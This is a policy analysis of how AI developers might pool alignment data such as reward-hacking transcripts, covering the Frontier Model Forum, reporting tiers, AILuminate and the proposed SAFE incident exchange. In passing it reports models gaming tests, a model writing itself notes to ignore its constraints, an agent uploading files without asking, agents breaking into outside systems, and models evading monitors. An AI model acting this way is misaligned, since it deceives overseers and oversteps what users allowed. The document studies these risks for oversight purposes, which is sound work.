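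Comparisons with other industries can't separate the effect of a pool's design from the effect of the industry around it. When airlines began pooling safety data, they already had a powerful regulator and decades of experience in investigating accidents. Companies that pool data to fight terrorism and child abuse have a common enemy and face public pressure to act. An AI consortium could copy the rules of these pools without having the conditions that made companies want to join.

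### How far the precedents fit alignment data

An alignment transcript is much less standardized than a file hash. Two companies can agree on exactly what a model did and still disagree about whether it cheated, especially if the instructions were ambiguous. A common format would need to record the prompt, transcript, label and model version, as well as how the developer scored the model's work and whether the transcript includes the model's private reasoning. Members could have all their reviewers label the same few hundred transcripts before pooling any data. If the reviewers often disagreed, a difference in cheating rates between two companies' models might come from the labels rather than the models.

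Transcripts also reveal more about a company's methods than threat data or flight records do. Michael Daniel, the Cyber Threat Alliance's president, argues that a security company's competitive edge comes mainly from its analysis and actions, "not the availability of raw data" (Daniel (2025), in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*). That is plausible for a list of malicious addresses, but less true of a developer's training tasks and scoring rules, which a rival could copy directly. Airlines risk less by sharing because they buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, and a rival would learn little from a flight record about how to build a better aircraft.

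Alignment data also goes out of date quickly. A terrorist video keeps the same hash for as long as people repost it, and airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, but a developer may replace the model described in a transcript within months. Waiting until after the model's release to share the transcript, which reduces antitrust risk, makes it older still. This problem is manageable if contributions keep arriving. Many cyber threat indicators also lose their value quickly, so the alliance's early system updated members' copies every five minutes. Alignment researchers don't need that speed, but a monthly supply would be far more useful than one large release. Older transcripts would still be useful for testing monitors.

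Anonymity is harder to provide. ASIAS hides airlines' identities because their records describe their own mistakes, whereas the Cyber Threat Alliance can name its contributors because their records describe attackers. ASIAS's large membership also makes anonymity easier. In a pool of only six AI companies, an average reveals a lot. If the average rate of cheating is 2% and one company knows its own rate is 1%, it can work out that the other five average 2.2%. Transcripts would be even harder to disguise, because models have recognisable ways of writing. Keeping them on a secure server would help more if a neutral party ran it and checked all results for identifying details before members saw them.

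Automatic recording may be the most useful idea to borrow from aviation. Aircraft log routine flights as well as bad ones, so analysts can reliably calculate how often something goes wrong. AI developers could similarly send the pool's holder a random sample of agent runs, along with every run that their monitors flagged. If six companies each sent 1,000 random runs a month, the pool would gain 72,000 a year. That would be plenty for measuring a behaviour that occurs in one run in 100, but it would include only about seven examples of a behaviour that occurs in one run in 10,000. Most examples of the rarest failures would therefore have to come from the flagged runs, and the holder would need to check that members were sending all of them.

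## What academics and open-weight developers can obtain

Academics and most open-weight developers are outside the Forum's information-sharing agreement, and the two groups would use a pool of alignment data differently. Academics want to study the records and publish the results. For a paper on reward hacking, they would need full transcripts with labels and model versions, permission to quote from them, and a way for other researchers to check the analysis. Read-only access on a secure server might be enough for this. Open-weight developers mainly want to train on the records, which read-only access would prevent.

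Open-weight developers also need safeguards that survive public release. A company that hosts its own model can filter its inputs and outputs and update the filter whenever a new jailbreak appears. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the filter, or train the model further until it stops refusing. The developer can't fix copies that other people have downloaded, so new jailbreaks are much more useful to it a month before release than a month after.

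The interests of academics and open-weight developers can conflict. Once developers have trained a model on a set of transcripts, academics can no longer use that set to test the model fairly. Some open-weight developers also publish their training data, so giving them confidential records could make those records public. A pool that served both groups would have to reserve some records for testing and set clear rules on republication.

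### Five routes out of a consortium

| Route | Rule | Who decides | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | For biology, experts review material first | The Forum | Briefs, reports and a jailbreak rating method, but no known dataset |
| Gated access | For the virology test, applicants must work on AI and biology | Unclear | The Forum says academics can obtain the test |
| Membership | A company must build or deploy frontier models at scale and help fund the Forum | The Forum | Six companies |
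| Grant | Applicants compete for money | The Forum, since 2025 | 23 grants, none known to include internal transcripts |
| Published reports | None that binds all developers | Each developer | OpenAI's incident reports, among others |

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum defines information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, but its own channel connects only its six members. The Forum plans to "develop, host and distribute" safety tools across the wider ecosystem. These could one day include data for outsiders, but the Forum has given no date or rules for access.

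The clearest rule on public release covers biology. The Frontier Model Forum promises on its *AI-Bio Workstream* page that domain experts will review material carefully before the Forum publishes it. There seems to be no equivalent rule for records of misaligned models.

Some academics get more informal access. According to its annual report, the Frontier Model Forum regularly brought members' staff together with outside biosafety experts to discuss threats, tests and safeguards. Three of its briefs drew on those meetings. Outside experts can influence the Forum's advice this way, but the discussions don't give them data to analyse or publish.

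Published reports have recently become more useful. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI. By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and published six reports with it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In one case, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, so that it would have a web page to cite.

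OpenAI found all six cases during training or evaluation, so outsiders could not have discovered most of them by querying a released model. OpenAI argued that decisions about AI need evidence that "people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". The reports are a real step towards that, but researchers can't estimate how common the behaviour is from six cases that OpenAI chose, and six is far too few to train on. The process is also internal and voluntary, as Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News.

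### The Forum's three reporting tiers

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) is the Frontier Model Forum's most detailed published policy on who should see what information. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm.

| Tier | Who may see the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, broad methods, main findings, limitations, full results on public benchmarks |
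| Trusted networks | Selected researchers, government agencies, other developers, important suppliers and go-betweens | Complete threat models, detailed methods and analysis, how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer and others who need the information to act on it, such as an evaluator or a security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

The argument for the tiers is that a safety report can be an information hazard. For example, if evaluators publish a finding that a particular model reliably corrects a mistake that ruins most attempts to grow a virus, a would-be attacker learns which model to use and what to ask it. The Forum also warns of an attention hazard, meaning that a report may draw people to a method of attack they had not considered. It therefore wants information to move to a wider tier only when there is high confidence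 that this is safe.

This argument is convincing for biology, but it creates a problem for research because the tier for many items depends on the result. If a test finds that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, the evaluators may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the hazard is lower. If four of ten tests found a dangerous ability, academics might see detailed methods only for the other six. Anyone who judged the quality of testing from the public record would then be relying on a skewed sample.

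Academics could correct for this if they belonged to a trusted network, but the Forum doesn't say how to apply to one. A researcher may need to know someone already in it.

The brief also contains some of the best public evidence of lowest-common-denominator disclosure at the Forum. Many experts thought that developers should publish how they enhance a model for a test, for example by giving it tools or training it further. Participants did not reach enough agreement on this, so the Forum took the more restrictive option and placed those details in the trusted tier. The Forum does not say whether the objections came from members or outside experts, and the disagreement was over a guideline, not any company's actual records.

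### Whether the hazard argument covers misalignment

Hazard is a much weaker reason to withhold an ordinary reward-hacking transcript, because a programmer who wanted to cheat on a test could easily think of the same trick.

Some misalignment records are more dangerous. If an agent broke into another company's systems, its transcript may contain working attack code and passwords. A transcript of a model evading a monitor shows what the monitor misses, and future models might learn the method if they are trained on the transcript. Developers can reduce these risks by removing passwords, waiting until the affected company has fixed the flaw, and adding a unique marker that lets other developers filter the files out of training data. The marker works only if those developers cooperate.

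The commercial reasons for withholding a transcript, such as the risk of distillation, may be stronger than those for withholding a biology test. The Frontier Model Forum lists "proprietary concerns" alongside misuse among its reasons for keeping training data private, and says that some detailed methods belong in the trusted tier because the benchmarks are proprietary.

The Forum also suggests letting information about a specific weakness circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. This rule could help show whether a developer is withholding data because of hazard or commercial secrecy. If a developer applied it to its reward-hacking logs and still refused to release them a year later, hazard would probably not be the main reason. Commercial secrecy might be reasonable, but the developer should then give that as its reason. As of September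 2026, the Forum's list of published documents included no reporting tiers for misalignment.

### Open-weight developers inside and outside the Forum

The Forum does not exclude companies for releasing open-weight models. Meta, Google and OpenAI are all members and have all released them. But Mistral, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and most other companies known mainly for open-weight models were not members in mid-2026.

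Some open-weight developers could plausibly qualify for membership, which would let them train on shared records, the use they need most. It is unclear whether any member has trained an open-weight model on these records. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can try to extract training records it has memorised.

Outside the Forum, open-weight developers have begun to publish safeguards. ITmedia's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み* (2026) lists several, including Shieldstral, a Mistral safety classifier that anyone may use and modify. Nvidia releases its Nemotron models with their datasets and training methods. These releases give outsiders more to work with than the Forum's briefs do. However, a classifier is a separate filter, so it helps a company that hosts an open-weight model but does not stop a malicious user from running the model without it.

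The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI may also exclude this group. The Information reported that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). They could become subject to the authority's standards later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then face rules they had little part in writing.

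A broader declaration includes more open-weight developers. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They agreed to provide early warnings and to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models. Google and Meta had not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Companies could also disclose risks in a few paragraphs of a report without sharing any data.

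The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that developers seeking antitrust protection to cooperate on security should have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give academics more models to study but none of the developers' internal records. Congress could apply the same idea more directly by requiring companies that use an antitrust exemption to release some of the safety data they exchange. That seems a fairer condition for an exemption on safety data, and it would not force anyone to publish a model.

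### Distillation and Chinese developers

The members' work against distillation makes it harder to admit Chinese developers. If DeepSeek or another company that Anthropic has accused of copying joined the existing agreement, it might read reports about its own accounts and learn how to avoid detection. Anthropic did not accuse Xiaomi, but American developers would probably also worry about sending it full transcripts. Export controls add a legal risk.

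But excluding these developers has a downside for safety. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese models as the global default for developers who want open weights, and cites independent tests that found them far easier to jailbreak than American ones. The institute wants American models to win this market, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of Chinese ones. But if it is right, the developers whose models most need better safety training are among the least likely to receive the Forum's data.

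Chinese companies can take part in some joint work on AI. On 22 October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which supports open standards for AI agents, announced that China's Ant Group had joined as a Gold Member. The foundation has 305 members and its main output is public, so a new member gains influence over the standards but little confidential information.

A safety consortium could follow the same principle by separating alignment data from reports about attackers and distillers. Chinese developers could then receive tests and short, cleaned transcripts without seeing threat intelligence. Publishing that material would be even simpler because nobody would have to decide which companies to trust.

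### AILuminate's public and withheld prompts

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics best known for benchmarks of computing speed, launched the AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The original English version has about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and invasion of privacy. Half are practice prompts, and anyone can download a sample of 1,200 from that half. MLCommons withholds the other half for official grading. Automated evaluators judge a model's answers, and the share of unsafe answers determines a grade from poor to excellent.

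The withheld prompts make it harder for a developer to train its model to pass the test. If a model gave safe answers to 99% of the practice prompts but only 85% of the withheld ones, it would probably be overfitted to the practice set. MLCommons can grade open-weight models in the same way as closed ones, so smaller developers can compare their models with the leading ones.

AILuminate uses prompts that people wrote for the benchmark, mostly harmful requests, rather than records pooled from developers. An alignment pool could still borrow its design by publishing a small sample of tasks that tempt a model to cheat, letting vetted developers train on a larger set, and reserving the rest for testing. Academics would get a reliable comparison between models, and open-weight developers would get training data.

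### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A second body, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is trying to collect incidents from many more companies. It formed in late July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. On 4 August the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

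According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the events that members would have to report include an AI system entering or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation, exposing confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Some near misses would also count. A company would have to report an incident even if its agent believed it was in a simulation, which would matter for incidents that begin in a test environment.

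The draft sets the following deadlines. The 72-hour limit comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which also notes the exceptions to the 30-day report.

| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
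| 90 days | Report on what it has fixed |

These deadlines are much shorter than the delays before several of the 2026 incidents became public, but they would not help with incidents nobody has noticed.

Members would also preserve prompts, records of the agent's steps and tool use, and its permissions and credentials. These logs would contain nearly everything an investigator would need. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. But preserving the logs would not by itself give researchers access to them, and the initial reports would be confidential.

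Outsiders would mostly receive what SAFE produced from the reports. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests this could include reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations. Open-weight developers could use the tests before a release. Independent researchers could also take part in the exchange, a clear advantage over the Forum. However, the draft's supporters have not said whether those researchers could publish work based on members' logs.

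SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and puts many of them in a public database. SAFE would be far more useful to academics if it also published reports with identifying details removed.

The first of the exchange's two serious gaps is that companies would have no formal legal protection for what they disclose. The 2015 cybersecurity law might cover some technical details, but a public account of an agent's break-in could become evidence in a lawsuit. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Nvidia helped write the proposal, and companies that support a draft may still hesitate to be the first to report an embarrassing incident.

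Second, the alliance lacks the companies with the most relevant records. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that its members did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, the four developers whose agents reached outside systems in 2026. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum, so they could encourage the two bodies to use compatible formats.

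The alliance also vets applicants. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that hundreds of companies were waiting and that some organisations might be unwelcome. He did not name any, so it is unclear whether Chinese developers could join.

SAFE would cover only some alignment data even if everyone joined. A model that cheats on a coding test inside its developer's own systems has not entered anyone else's network, so most reward hacking would probably go unreported. The exchange was still a request for comments in early September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, and there is no public sign that it has started taking reports since.

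### How hard it is for researchers to get records

No survey seems to measure how often academics ask developers for internal safety data and how often developers refuse. Most of the available research is instead about outsiders reporting flaws to the companies that need to fix them.

Even reporting a flaw to a developer is difficult. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* found that experienced researchers often don't know where to send a report, and that reporting a flaw to one developer doesn't make it faster to report to another. Many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* adds that outside evaluators have no legal protection. Some researchers fear that a company will suspend their accounts or sue them. The paper recommends that developers promise not to act against those who test in good faith.

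These obstacles suggest, but don't prove, that access to internal records is worse, because a company has more reason to welcome a free bug report than a request for its logs. A short survey of academics could test this by covering what they requested, who decided, how long it took and whether they could publish. The Forum could easily run one among its own grantees.

### Private sharing or publication

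The main argument for sharing privately is that companies would often share nothing otherwise. A company's legal and communications staff may approve sending a rival a finding that they would never approve for publication, because private sharing carries less risk of bad publicity. The members also run many of the most widely used models, so a warning that reaches only six companies could still protect a lot of people.

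Critics reply that private sharing widens the gap in safety knowledge between members and everyone else. Members would learn from six companies' failures, while academics could study only the published cases and would find it harder to challenge a developer's claim that its model is safe. Open-weight developers would fall behind on safety, which could make it easier to argue for restricting their models.

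Both arguments can be right, and the disagreement depends partly on whether private sharing replaces publication. Suppose developers make 100 useful findings a year and publish 20, and a private channel then lets members exchange 60. If members still publish 20, outsiders get as much as before, though they are further behind members. If members publish only 10 because they feel that sharing privately has fulfilled their duty, outsiders get 10 fewer findings a year than before.

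Private sharing does not appear to have ended publication so far. OpenAI and Anthropic published their cross-evaluation after signing the 2025 agreement, and OpenAI later published its six misalignment reports. But public pressure after the 2026 incidents probably explains some of that openness, and outsiders cannot know how many findings the companies chose not to publish.

The members could reduce the conflict by setting a publication date for each record when they first share it. The 12-month period in the Forum's biology tiers would be a reasonable starting point for reward-hacking transcripts. A contributor could ask for a longer delay but would have to say whether its reason was safety, privacy, law or competition. The Forum could publish the number of requests made for each reason.
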